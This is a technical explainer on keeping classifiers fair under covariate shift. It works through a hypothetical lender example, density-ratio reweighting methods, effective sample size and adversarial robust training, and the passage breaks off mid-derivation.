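# Training fair classifiers under covariate shift, with and without data from the target population

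## Fairness criteria, covariate shift and what may be known of the target

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. In machine learning, a training algorithm builds the rule from labelled examples, which are past cases recorded with their true class. Banks use classifiers to decide on loan applications, hospitals to flag patients at risk, and insurers to predict who will have high medical costs. Because these decisions affect people, researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether a classifier treats groups such as men and women alike, and how to train one that does.

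Most research on fair classification measures fairness on the same kind of data that supplied the training examples. The classifier is then used on a different population, such as people in another country, people in a later year, or people whom earlier decision-makers turned away. The population that supplied the labelled data is the source population, and the one on which the classifier makes its decisions is the target population. Covariate shift is one kind of difference between them, in which the mix of people changes but the probability of the outcome for any given kind of person stays the same. Under covariate shift, the same classifier can treat groups equally in the source population and unequally in the target population. Several training methods aim to prevent this, and they differ mainly in how much the user must know about the target population.

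### Three criteria

The criteria use four symbols. X is the features, the facts about a person that the classifier takes as input, such as income or past debts. A is the group attribute, such as sex or race. Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 for the favourable one, and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction. For a lender, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the lender grants the loan.

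Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. For any two groups a and a′:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′)

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) repeated two older objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by accepting creditworthy people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages match. This can happen unintentionally if the training data contain few members of the second group. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect classifier, which accepts exactly those who would repay, violates demographic parity.

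Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed two criteria that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a′)

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default, whose rate of acceptance is the false positive rate:

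P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a′), for y = 0 and y = 1

A perfect classifier always satisfies both criteria, but both depend on the outcome Y. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that these criteria rely on recorded outcomes being free of bias. Checking the criteria also requires outcomes, which causes much of the difficulty under covariate shift because outcomes are usually unavailable for the target population.

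Exact equality is rare, so researchers report a fairness gap, the difference between groups in the rate that the criterion compares. Equalized odds has two gaps, one for each value of y.

### How the question arose

Hardt and colleagues worked with a single joint distribution of features, group and outcome. Their method takes a trained score and picks a threshold for each group so that the rates match across groups on data from that distribution. They did not consider what happens to the rates on a different distribution.

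In *Discriminatory Transfer* (2017), Lan and Huan studied transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it has learned on one task for another. On a dataset of crime rates in American communities, two standard transfer algorithms improved accuracy but reduced fairness, which had initially been high. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) described a problem that nearly every lender faces. A bank learns who defaults only among the people it approved, yet it applies the resulting classifier to everyone who applies. Suppose past loan officers screened one group more harshly. The members of that group who were approved are unusually good risks, so a threshold that equalizes true positive rates among approved borrowers will be too strict for the group's applicants as a whole. Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 applicants and found that, at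 every setting they tried, the disadvantaged group's threshold was higher than it would have been with data on all applicants. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the unfairness that remains after the adjustment hurts the same group that the old policy hurt.

By 2019 the experimental results conflicted, since another team had found that fairness did carry over to new tasks. Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, noted this and complained that neither side had a theory of when fairness transfers. They wrote the problem as an inequality in which the gap in the target is at most the gap in the source plus some ε, which leaves the question of how large ε is.

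In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) drew source and target samples from German credit data that differed by a controlled amount, then tested two existing methods that equalize true positive rates on the source. With both methods, the gap between men and women in the target tended to widen as the shift grew.

### A lender with three kinds of applicant

A hypothetical lender illustrates the mechanism in isolation. It uses a single feature x, a credit grade of 1, 2 or 3, and accepts applicants with grade 2 or 3. Applicants belong to either group A or group B. (In formulas, A always means the attribute.) At any given grade, both groups repay at the same rate.

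| Grade x | Repayment rate, both groups | Source: share of each group | Target: share of group A | Target: share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

In the source, the lender accepts half of each group. In each group, the share of applicants who would repay is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.425, and the share who would repay and have an acceptable grade is 0.125 + 0.2 = 0.325. The true positive rate is therefore 0.325 / 0.425 = 0.765. The false positive rate, calculated the same way, is 0.304. Both groups have the same figures, so the classifier satisfies all three criteria exactly.

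Now the lender opens in a new region. Group A has the same mix of grades there, but more members of group B have grade 1. The lender accepts 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 of group B. Of all group B applicants, 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.32 would repay, and 0.18 would both repay and get the loan, so the true positive rate is 0.5625. The false positive rate drops to 0.176. All three criteria now fail, with gaps of 0.2 in acceptance, about 0.2 in true positive rates and about 0.13 in false positive rates, although no repayment rate in the table has changed.

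The true positive rate falls because a larger share of group B's repayers have grade 1, where the lender turns everyone down. That share is 24% in the source and 44% in the target. Repayers with grade 2 still get loans, as before.

One could object that the lender does nothing wrong here, since it applies the same standard to both groups, accepting anyone with at least an even chance of repaying. This is a fair objection to the criteria, and covariate shift does not settle it. But under covariate shift, someone who has chosen equal opportunity as the fairness criterion, for legal or other reasons, cannot assume that a classifier that met it in the source population will meet it in the target.

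### What stays the same and what changes

Rezaei and colleagues write the source distribution under covariate shift as P_src(x, a) · P(y | x, a) and the target distribution as P_trg(x, a) · P(y | x, a). The first factor, the mix of features and group membership, may differ between the two populations, but the second is the same in both.

Other work leaves the group out and holds P(Y | X) fixed instead. This is the usual definition outside fairness research, as in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), and Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, use it too. The two assumptions are easy to confuse, and neither implies the other. P(Y | X) is an average over the groups:

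P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) · P(A = a | X = x)

In a modified version of the example, group A repays at a rate of 0.6 at grade 2 and group B at 0.4. If the source has equal numbers of each group at that grade, the average is 0.5. If the target has three members of group B for every member of group A, the average falls to 0.45 even though neither group's rate has changed, so P(Y | X, A) is constant and P(Y | X) is not. P(Y | X) can also stay constant while P(Y | X, A) changes. If the group rates move to 0.7 and 0.3 and the group sizes stay equal, the average remains 0.5. A lender who checked only P(Y | X) would miss that repayment had risen in group A and fallen in group B. The two assumptions coincide when group membership does not help predict the outcome once the features are known, as in the original table.

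For fairness, the version that includes the group is safer to state, because every criterion compares groups. Readers still have to check which version an author means. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected the definitions of covariate shift then in use and found that some contradicted each other, including one that required P(Y | X) to change. Some confusion remains, as the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X), with no condition on the outcomes.

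Under label shift, the rate of the outcome changes, while the distribution of features among people with a given outcome stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues associate covariate shift with problems where the features cause the outcome, and label shift with problems where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a version for fairness in which P(X | Y, A) is fixed and the outcome rate may change differently in each group. Under that assumption, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds still does so after the shift, while one that satisfies demographic parity generally does not.

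In the lender example, group B's overall repayment rate fell from 0.425 to 0.32. Under covariate shift, the repayment rates at grades 1, 2 and 3 stay at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If label shift had caused the same fall, the distribution of grades would have stayed the same among repayers and among defaulters, and the repayment rates at the three grades would have dropped to about 0.14, 0.39 and 0.72. A lender who makes the wrong assumption will therefore misjudge every applicant's risk.

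The subject matter does not always determine whether to assume covariate shift or label shift. Both are plausible in lending, where Rezaei and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with loan applicants and Asiaee and Aryan give creditworthiness indicators as a case for label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of the two assumptions to their intuitive appeal and ease of computation, and cites critics who find either one alone insufficient for common tasks. Barrainkua and colleagues think that most real shifts combine several kinds.

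Concept shift means that the relation between features and outcome changes. If a recession cuts the repayment rate at grade 2 from 0.5 to 0.3, estimates from the source data will be wrong for the target, and no reweighting of the applicants can correct them. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues regarded such problems as impossible to solve when the features shift too. This still seems right unless we have some target outcomes or make a further assumption.

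The mildest change, often called demographic shift, alters only the group sizes, P(A), and leaves the distribution within each group the same. It is a special case of covariate shift under the definition that includes the group, but for a fixed classifier it does not affect any of the three criteria, because each conditions on the group. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) give an example with acceptance rates of 80% in one group and 40% in the other. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40%, while the gap between the groups stays at 40 points. They define unfairness as this change in the overall rate. A classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall acceptance rate does not depend on group sizes. This equivalence covers only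 shifts in group sizes. In the source population, the lender's overall acceptance rate is 0.5 whatever the group sizes, but this stability gives no protection if the grades within group B change.

Giguere and colleagues write in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022) that earlier fairness assurances often become invalid when some subgroups grow more or less common. This is consistent with the point above if the subgroups that change size are not the groups being compared. For example, if the criterion compares men with women, and older applicants become more common only among the women, the women's acceptance rate will usually change, as group B's did. Retraining can also invalidate these assurances, because a new mix of groups can lead the training algorithm to produce a different classifier.

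### What the lender may know about the target

How much of this the lender can detect, let alone correct, depends on the data it has from the new region.

The best case is to have labelled data from the target. Schumann and colleagues assume a small labelled sample from the target, including group membership, and a large one from the source. The lender can then measure every gap directly, without assuming covariate shift, but a small sample makes the measurements imprecise. Among 100 labelled applicants from group B, about 32 would be repayers, and a true positive rate measured on 32 people has a standard error of roughly 0.09, which is large compared with a gap of 0.2. Lenders also learn whether applicants repay only some time after making the loan, and they never learn this for applicants they reject.

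More often the lender has an unlabelled target sample, which records people's features and group membership but not their outcomes. A file of all applications, granted or not, is an example. Rezaei and colleagues work in this setting. The lender can check demographic parity by counting, because acceptance depends only on the grade, and would find that group B's rate is 0.3. Equal opportunity is harder to check because nobody knows which applicants would repay. But under covariate shift the repayment rate at each grade is the same in both populations, so the lender can multiply the target's share of applicants at each grade by the source's repayment rate. This gives the correct figure, 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.5625, without any target outcomes. Most methods for this setting extend that calculation, for instance by weighting source applicants by the density ratio, which is how much more common their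 features are in the target than in the source. The calculation also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target also occurs in the source. If the new region had applicants with a grade of 4, the lender would have no repayment rate to multiply by.

The unlabelled sample cannot confirm that the assumption holds. Suppose group B's repayment rates in the new region were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The sample of grades would look the same, but the group's true positive rate would be 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75, and the gap to group A would almost disappear. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point for a related problem. More unlabelled data give a more precise estimate of how features are distributed in the target population, but without an assumption that links the two populations, they do not determine how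 outcomes depend on those features.

Sometimes the target sample lacks group membership, and then even demographic parity cannot be measured. Coston and colleagues had in mind insurers and mobile-money lenders that enter new markets with plenty of features but no outcomes. The law often prevents them from recording protected attributes or joining those attributes to the rest of the data. If the two groups are equally large, the pooled target applicants in the example have grades in the proportions 0.6, 0.225 and 0.175. The lender would see these proportions if only group B had moved, which gives a gap of 0.2, and also if both groups had moved halfway, which gives no gap. Guessing the group from the grade does not help. In the source each grade is half group A and half group B, so a lender who applied those proportions to the target would estimate an acceptance rate of 0.4 for both groups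 and find no gap, even if the true gap were 0.2.

Coston and colleagues also treat the reverse case, in which the target data include the group and the source data do not. The lender can then count acceptances by group, but can estimate only P(Y | X), not P(Y | X, A). This is a practical reason to prefer the definition without the group, though it does not make the assumption more likely to hold.

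A target is unseen when no data from it are available during training. Barrainkua and colleagues mention targets that lie in the future, and language systems whose possible contexts nobody could list. A developer may still have several source domains, such as hospitals or states, each with its own labelled data. Differences among them give some idea of what tends to vary and what tends to stay the same, and the developer can leave one domain out of training and use it as a stand-in for the target. Both uses assume that the real target differs in the same ways as the source domains do. Several source domains are not always available, though. Of eleven methods that *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists under covariate shift alone, in the loose sense of the term, two use more than one source domain, two use target data, and seven use only a single source.

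With one source and an unseen target, the data contain no information about the direction or size of the shift. Group B's acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0, if all its members had grade 1, to 1, if none of them did, and both extremes are compatible with unchanged repayment rates. The developer has to choose in advance a set of targets to consider, called the uncertainty set.

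## Reweighting the training data with an unlabelled target sample

The lender from the earlier example can find the gap of 0.2 in acceptance rates by counting acceptances in a file of applications from the new region. With 400 applicants from each group, the standard error of that gap is about 0.03. Training for demographic parity is also straightforward, because each group's acceptance rate is an average of the classifier's outputs on the target sample. Rezaei and colleagues note that demographic parity is then a linear constraint on those outputs.

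For equal opportunity, the lender has to borrow outcomes from the source, which covariate shift and overlap allow.

### Borrowing outcomes from the source

The true positive rate of group a in the target is a fraction:

TPR(a) = P_trg(Ŷ = 1, Y = 1 | A = a) / P_trg(Y = 1 | A = a)

The denominator is the sum, over all feature values x, of P_trg(x | a) · P(Y = 1 | x, a). Covariate shift allows the lender to take the second factor from the source. Overlap allows it to multiply and divide the first factor by P_src(x | a), which is never zero where P_trg(x | a) is positive. Each term becomes P_src(x | a) · w(x, a) · P(Y = 1 | x, a), where

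w(x, a) = P_trg(x | a) / P_src(x | a)

is the density ratio within the group. The sum is now an average over the source members of group a, in which each person counts w(x, a) times. The same step works for the numerator, which includes only the people the classifier accepts:

TPR(a) = E_src[w(X, a) · Y · Ŷ | A = a] / E_src[w(X, a) · Y | A = a]

The lender adds up the weights of the group's accepted repayers in the source data and divides the sum by the total weight of all the group's repayers in that data.

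For group B, the weights at grades 1, 2 and 3 are 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 and 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4. Of every 1,000 source applicants in group B, 100 are repayers with grade 1, 125 are repayers with grade 2 and 200 are repayers with grade 3. After weighting, they count as 140, 100 and 80. The lender accepts grades 2 and 3, so the true positive rate is 180 / 320 = 0.5625, which matches the earlier calculation from repayment rates. The same calculation for defaulters gives a false positive rate of 120 / 680 = 0.176.

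Kallus and Zhou proved a slightly more general version, in which the weights need to be right only up to a factor that may differ between groups, because the factor cancels in the fraction. If group B grew from a quarter of all applicants to a half, the ratios of joint densities would double to 2.8, 1.6 and 0.8, and the rate would still be 0.5625. A lender can therefore use a separate sample from each group without knowing how large the groups are.

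Kallus and Zhou applied the formula to records of police stops in New York City. They trained a model to predict which suspects carried a weapon, then set thresholds so that it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group among those the police had stopped. After weighting to represent the city's whole population, the estimated rates were 11% for white residents, 14% for Black residents and 20% for white Hispanic residents. Kallus and Zhou had no data on individual residents, so they derived the weights from census counts by precinct and race. They assumed that, within each precinct and race, the remaining features had the same distribution among stopped people as in the whole population. This is a strong assumption because those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion, which exist only for people who were stopped.

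### Repairing the lender's rule

Suppose the lender keeps its rule for group A and accepts a share q of group B's applicants with grade 1, chosen at random. Group B's acceptance rate in the target becomes 0.3 + 0.7q, which reaches 0.5 when q = 2/7 (about 0.29). Its true positive rate becomes (0.18 + 0.14q) / 0.32, which reaches group A's 0.765 when q is about 0.46.

Neither value of q satisfies both criteria. Setting q to 2/7 restores demographic parity but leaves group B's true positive rate at 0.69. Setting it to 0.46 restores equal opportunity but raises group B's acceptance rate to 0.62, well above group A's. The higher value is also expensive, because only one in five of the additional borrowers repays. The lender could reach demographic parity more cautiously by keeping its rule for group B and rejecting 80% of group A's grade 2 applicants, which lowers group A's acceptance rate to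 0.3 to match group B's.

A rule adjusted to be fair in the new region is no longer fair in the source population. With q = 2/7, the lender accepts 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/7 = 0.643 of group B there and 0.5 of group A, a gap of 0.143. With q = 0.46, the true positive rates in the source population differ by 0.11. An auditor who tested on the training data would therefore call the repaired classifier unfair, and would have passed the original. A lender that operates in both regions may need a separate rule for each.

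### Estimating the density ratio

With three grades, the lender can calculate the weights by counting. Counting is unreliable when there are many features, because most combinations then occur once or never. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, use counts to estimate how likely each kind of person was to enter the training data, and they quote an error bound that depends on how common the rarest kind is. For 1,000 equally common kinds of applicant and 10,000 target records, the bound at 90% confidence is about 1, which is uninformative because probabilities only range from 0 to 1.

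Another option is to estimate the two densities separately and divide. Densities are hard to estimate with many features, and a small error in a small denominator produces a large error in the ratio, so most methods estimate the ratio directly.

In the simplest direct method, the lender pools the two samples, marks each record as source or target, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the samples are the same size and c(x) is the probability that a record with features x comes from the target, the density ratio is c(x) / (1 − c(x)). At grade 1 in group B, c is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583, so the ratio is 1.4, as before. Coston and colleagues used logistic regression for this step. They note that it has the lowest possible variance in large samples when the logistic form is correct, but performs poorly when the form is wrong. If the labelled records are themselves part of the target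 file, as approved loans are part of all applications, the weight is one divided by the probability that a record has a label.

Kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2006, assigns a weight to each source record so that, for a large family of functions at once, weighted averages over the source match plain averages over the target. The user defines this family by choosing a kernel, which measures how similar two records are.

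The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) estimates r(x), the ratio of the target density to the source density. Multiplying the source density by a candidate r gives an estimate of the target density, and KLIEP chooses the r that brings this estimate closest to the true target in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that this divergence equals a constant minus E_trg[log r(X)]. KLIEP therefore maximizes the average of log r over the target sample, while requiring r to average 1 over the source sample. Without this requirement, making r larger everywhere would always increase the average of log r.

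Least-squares importance fitting, or LSIF, minimizes the squared error of r over the source:

E_src[(r(X) − w(X))²] = E_src[r(X)²] − 2 E_trg[r(X)] + constant

The part that depends on r does not involve the true ratio w, so it can be computed from the two samples. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) describes KLIEP as potentially slow and recommends a version of LSIF with a closed-form solution.

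In the loan example, all four methods return 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4 if the estimate can take any value at each grade. With many features, they give different answers because each smooths differently between the observed records. Even an imperfect correction can be much better than none. In a synthetic test in *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023), the uncorrected estimate of a target average did not improve as the samples grew, and every correction, including kernel mean matching and KLIEP, had a smaller error.

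Estimated weights can also mislead users about how strongly to regularize a model, meaning how much to penalize its complexity. Users often make this choice by measuring the model's weighted error on held-out source data. The experiments in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) found that a range of weight estimators led to too little regularization for the target. Newer methods put more restrictions on the ratio. KLIEP imposes a single equality, whereas the neural networks in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) must also match higher moments of the target and limit the mean squared weight.

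### Weighting the loss and the fairness constraint

Training with weights means choosing the classifier f that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · loss(f(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ), subject to weighted fairness gap ≤ τ

where the sum runs over the n source records and τ is the largest gap the user will tolerate. Here wᵢ is the ratio of joint densities, so that the loss also reflects the sizes of the groups. For equal opportunity, the gap is the difference between two weighted true positive rates. For demographic parity, the user can compute it either from weighted source records or directly from the target sample.

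The weights in the loss matter less than the weights in the constraint. Coston and colleagues point out that the best unconstrained predictor is P(Y = 1 | x) in both populations, and that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training on unweighted source data will find it for every x that occurs in the source population. Weights in the loss help when the model is too simple to fit everyone and must favour some people over others. The fairness gap, however, depends on how common each kind of person is, no matter how flexible the model is. In the example, the lender's rule fails in the new region even though the lender knows every repayment rate exactly.

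*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows that the equalized odds constraint needs no weights if, among people with the same outcome and group, the features used for prediction have the same distribution in both populations. The loan example does not meet this condition, because grade 1 becomes more common among group B's repayers.

Du and Wu tested both sets of weights in 2021 on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They created a shift by including 70% of people with at least ten years of education in the training data and 30% of the others. Their fairness criterion was demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates for men and women. Acceptance rates jump whenever a prediction flips, which makes the gap between them hard to optimize, so Du and Wu replaced it with the weighted covariance between sex and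 distance from the decision boundary. When the covariance exceeded a tolerance, they added the square of the excess to the loss as a penalty. To guard against errors in the estimated weights, they also trained with the least favourable weights within a range around the estimates.

An ordinary fair logistic regression had a gap of 0.023 on the training data and 0.096 on the test data. Weighting only the loss did not help, as the test gap was 0.105. Weighting the constraint as well reduced it to 0.042, with an accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 78.8% for logistic regression with no fairness constraint. Results on a Dutch census dataset were similar, with test gaps of 0.099, 0.081 and 0.041 for the same three methods. These results support weighting the constraint, but they are weaker evidence for using a target sample, because a variant that chose its weights without any target data had an even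 smaller gap on Adult, 0.024, and was only about one percentage point less accurate.

### How weights shrink the sample

A weighted average can be correct on average but very imprecise if a few heavily weighted records dominate it. If the weights average 1, n weighted records carry roughly as much information as n / E_src[w²] unweighted ones, a number called the effective sample size. For group B, the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 1.4² + 0.25 × 0.8² + 0.25 × 0.4² = 1.18, so 1,000 source applicants carry about as much information as 850 unweighted ones. If the lender knows the weights exactly, its estimate of group B's true positive rate has a standard error of about 0.03, compared with about 0.09 for the earlier estimate from 100 labelled target applicants.

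True positive rates are hard to measure even without a shift. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020), estimates of the gap varied widely with 50 to 200 labelled cases, and adding unlabelled data from the same population reduced the error.

Reweighting can lose far more information than in the loan example. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with the same variance in both populations, and the means differ by d standard deviations. If z is the distance from the source mean in standard deviations, the density ratio is exp(dz − d²/2), and the mean squared weight is exp(d²). At d = 1 the mean squared weight is 2.7, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 368. At d = 2 it is 55, and the effective sample size is about 18. With several independent features the values of d² add up, so sixteen features that each shift by only half a standard deviation also reduce the effective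 sample size by a factor of 55.

Rezaei and colleagues give this same case, equal variances and slightly different means, as an example of an infinite mean squared weight. They are mistaken, since exp(d²) is finite for every d. Only the largest possible weight is infinite, because the density ratio keeps growing in one tail. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri had already distinguished unbounded weights from an infinite mean squared weight in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010). They showed that for normal distributions the mean squared weight is finite if the target's variance is less than twice the source's. Otherwise it is infinite.

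The distinction matters because the mean squared weight controls the error. For a fixed classifier and weights no larger than M, Cortes and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

target loss ≤ weighted source loss + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 E_src[w²] log(1/δ) / n)

If M is infinite but the mean squared weight is finite, a guarantee still holds, though the error falls a little more slowly, as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). In one simulation, weighted training succeeded fairly quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points. A source that is too narrow contains very few people from the outer parts of the target, and they receive enormous weights.

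A common remedy is to clip the weights at a maximum, which Kallus and Zhou set at 10. Clipping reduces variance but introduces bias, which can make a classifier look fairer than it is. If the lender clipped group B's weights at 1, it would estimate a true positive rate of 0.18 / 0.28 = 0.64 instead of 0.56, and would understate the gap by 0.08. This happens because the people who have become more common have the large weights, and in this example the lender turns those people away.

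Another remedy is to shrink the weights towards 1. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) worked out how far to shrink them when only the sizes of the groups change. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of a hospital dataset and 30% of the region where the model will be used. Full correction would give this group 30% of the total weight, but the share that minimizes their error bound lies between 10% and 30%. It is closer to 10% when the minority sample is small or the groups are similar, and it approaches 30% as the data grow. Their result concerns the loss. In a fairness constraint, shrinking the weights would pull the estimated gap towards its source value, as clipping does.

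Most of this theory takes the weights as known. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) gives guarantees that also cover estimating the weights. It shows how many source and target records are enough to estimate the target average of any bounded quantity to within ε. If both populations are normal, not too far apart, and have k features, a number of records proportional to k²/ε² is enough. For other distributions, the method estimates the two densities separately, divides them, and gives zero weight to source records whose ratio exceeds a limit B. With accurate enough density estimates, on the order of B²/ε² labelled records are enough, provided that few people in the target have ratios near or above B. Estimating the densities separately is therefore more workable than many researchers had believed.

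For weights from logistic regression, the general guarantee of error at most ε requires a number of records that grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the error could take 256 times as much data. This is an upper limit, and it improves to the usual 1/ε² for normal distributions with known covariance. If a share 2ε of the target has density ratios above B, no method can guarantee error ε with fewer than about B/ε labelled records, even when both densities are known exactly.

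A true positive rate is a ratio of two such averages, which makes it harder to estimate than either. Only 32% of group B would repay, so errors of ε in both averages can change the group's true positive rate by nearly 5ε. To know that rate to within 0.05, the lender needs to estimate both averages to within about 0.01.

Adil and Błasiok also compare kernel mean matching with fitting a model of the outcome on the source data and averaging its predictions over the target data. The standard analysis gives both methods the same sample requirements, so it does not explain why kernel mean matching often does better in practice.

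### When group membership is missing

All the formulas so far require the group attribute in both samples. Coston and colleagues proposed two weighting methods for cases where one sample lacks it. Both methods aim for score parity, a version of demographic parity that compares the groups' average scores.

Prevalence-constrained covariate shift (PCCS) is used when only the source data record the group. It starts from density-ratio weights based on the features alone, then looks for the closest set of weights that gives every group nearly the same weighted share of positive outcomes while keeping each group's total weight fixed. A classifier trained on the reweighted data should give the groups similar average scores, provided its scores are roughly unbiased. However, the method does not measure fairness in the target population. In the loan example with equally large groups, the starting weights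 would be 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7 for both groups. The weighted repayment rates would already be equal, so PCCS would leave the weights unchanged and the gap of 0.2 would remain.

Target-fair covariate shift (TFCS) is used when only the target sample records group membership. It measures differences in scores between groups directly on that sample. Each round trains a classifier on weighted source data and calculates how a small change in each record's weight would alter the classifier's parameters. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the estimated target loss plus λ times the squared differences in average score between groups, where λ sets how much fairness counts. Different starting weights may lead to different solutions.

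Coston and colleagues tested both methods in 2019 with logistic regression on two datasets. The first was a survey of American medical spending, where the source was people earning less than $21,000 a year, the target was everyone else, and the task was to predict high costs. The second, modelled on a real lender's records, covered mobile-money loans in two East African countries. The table gives the AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) and the largest difference, in percentage points, between the positive prediction rates of any two of four groups. All figures are for the target.

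| Training method | Medical: AUC | Medical: largest gap | Loans: AUC | Loans: largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target data with labels, no fairness step | 0.800 | 27.7 | 0.658 | 14.5 |
| Source data, unadjusted | 0.799 | 30.2 | 0.642 | 8.1 |
| Density-ratio weights only | 0.786 | 21.1 | 0.639 | 7.2 |
| Fairness correction on source only | 0.799 | 18.5 | 0.640 | 7.7 |
| PCCS | 0.788 | 14.3 | 0.630 | 3.3 |
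| TFCS | 0.708 | 3.4 | 0.639 | 4.4 |

Both methods produced smaller gaps between groups than the alternatives that handled only the shift or only fairness. On the medical data, PCCS left a 14-point gap between two groups. TFCS nearly closed the gap but lost much of the model's accuracy, partly because Coston and colleagues had set λ high to show how far the gap could fall. On the loan data, the model trained in the other country was fairer than the one trained on the target itself, so a shift does not always make a model less fair.

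If neither sample records group membership, a lender might estimate the probability that each person belongs to each group. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) describes estimators in which a person counts towards each group in proportion to that probability. Under covariate shift, the relation between features and group may change, so probabilities learned in one population can be wrong in another. In the loan example, with equally large groups, group B makes up half of the applicants with grade 1 in the source but 58% in the target.

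Singh (2021), in *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute*, tried to avoid estimating the group. In this method, experts name features closely related to the group, such as marital status for sex, and training penalizes correlation between these features and the predictions on the target sample. Singh combined this penalty with a density-weighted loss. On Adult and the medical survey, the combination did no better than deleting the related features, which cut the gap between men and women from 0.30 to 0.10 on Adult and from 0.13 to 0.06 on the survey. On the survey, strengthening the penalty from its lowest setting mostly widened the gap, from 0.07 to as much as 0.21.

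The Adult experiment was a poor test of the weights, though, because the source and target did not overlap. Singh put people below the median age in the source and everyone else in the target, and age was one of the features. The true density ratio was therefore zero for every training record.

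## Training against the worst-case labels of a known target

Reweighting cannot help where the source data doesn't cover the target population. If applicants with grade 4 appear in the new region, a classifier trained on grades 1 to 3 has to extrapolate. Rezaei and colleagues developed a method that uses the same inputs as reweighting. It treats the outcomes in the target sample as unknown and trains the classifier against the least favourable outcomes that are still consistent with the source data.

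The method adds a fairness criterion to a classifier that Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, designed for covariate shift alone.

### Less confidence where the source has less data

Liu and Ziebart describe training as a game between two players. The predictor P gives each person in the target a probability of a positive outcome. The adversary Q is a mathematical device that assigns its own outcome probabilities, and the predictor's loss is calculated as if Q were true. The loss is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability P gave to the actual outcome. If a lender predicts repayment with probability 0.88, the prediction has a loss of 0.13 if the applicant repays and 2.1 if the applicant defaults. A prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 either way.

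Against an adversary with no restrictions, the best prediction would be 0.5 for everyone. Liu and Ziebart therefore require Q to reproduce chosen statistics of the labelled source data, such as the number of repayers and their total income:

min over P, max over Q, of E_trg[−log P(Y | X)] with Y drawn from Q,
subject to E_src[φ(X, Y)] being the same under Q as in the labelled data

Here φ is the list of statistics to match. The loss is an average over the target, while the restriction applies to the source. (In other methods the adversary chooses the target population itself. Here the population is known and only its outcomes are open.) At the solution P and Q coincide. They are the most uncertain probabilities on the target, in the sense of highest entropy, that still match the source statistics. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), take a simple form:

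log-odds of P(Y = 1 | x) = [P_src(x) / P_trg(x)] × θ · (φ(x, 1) − φ(x, 0))

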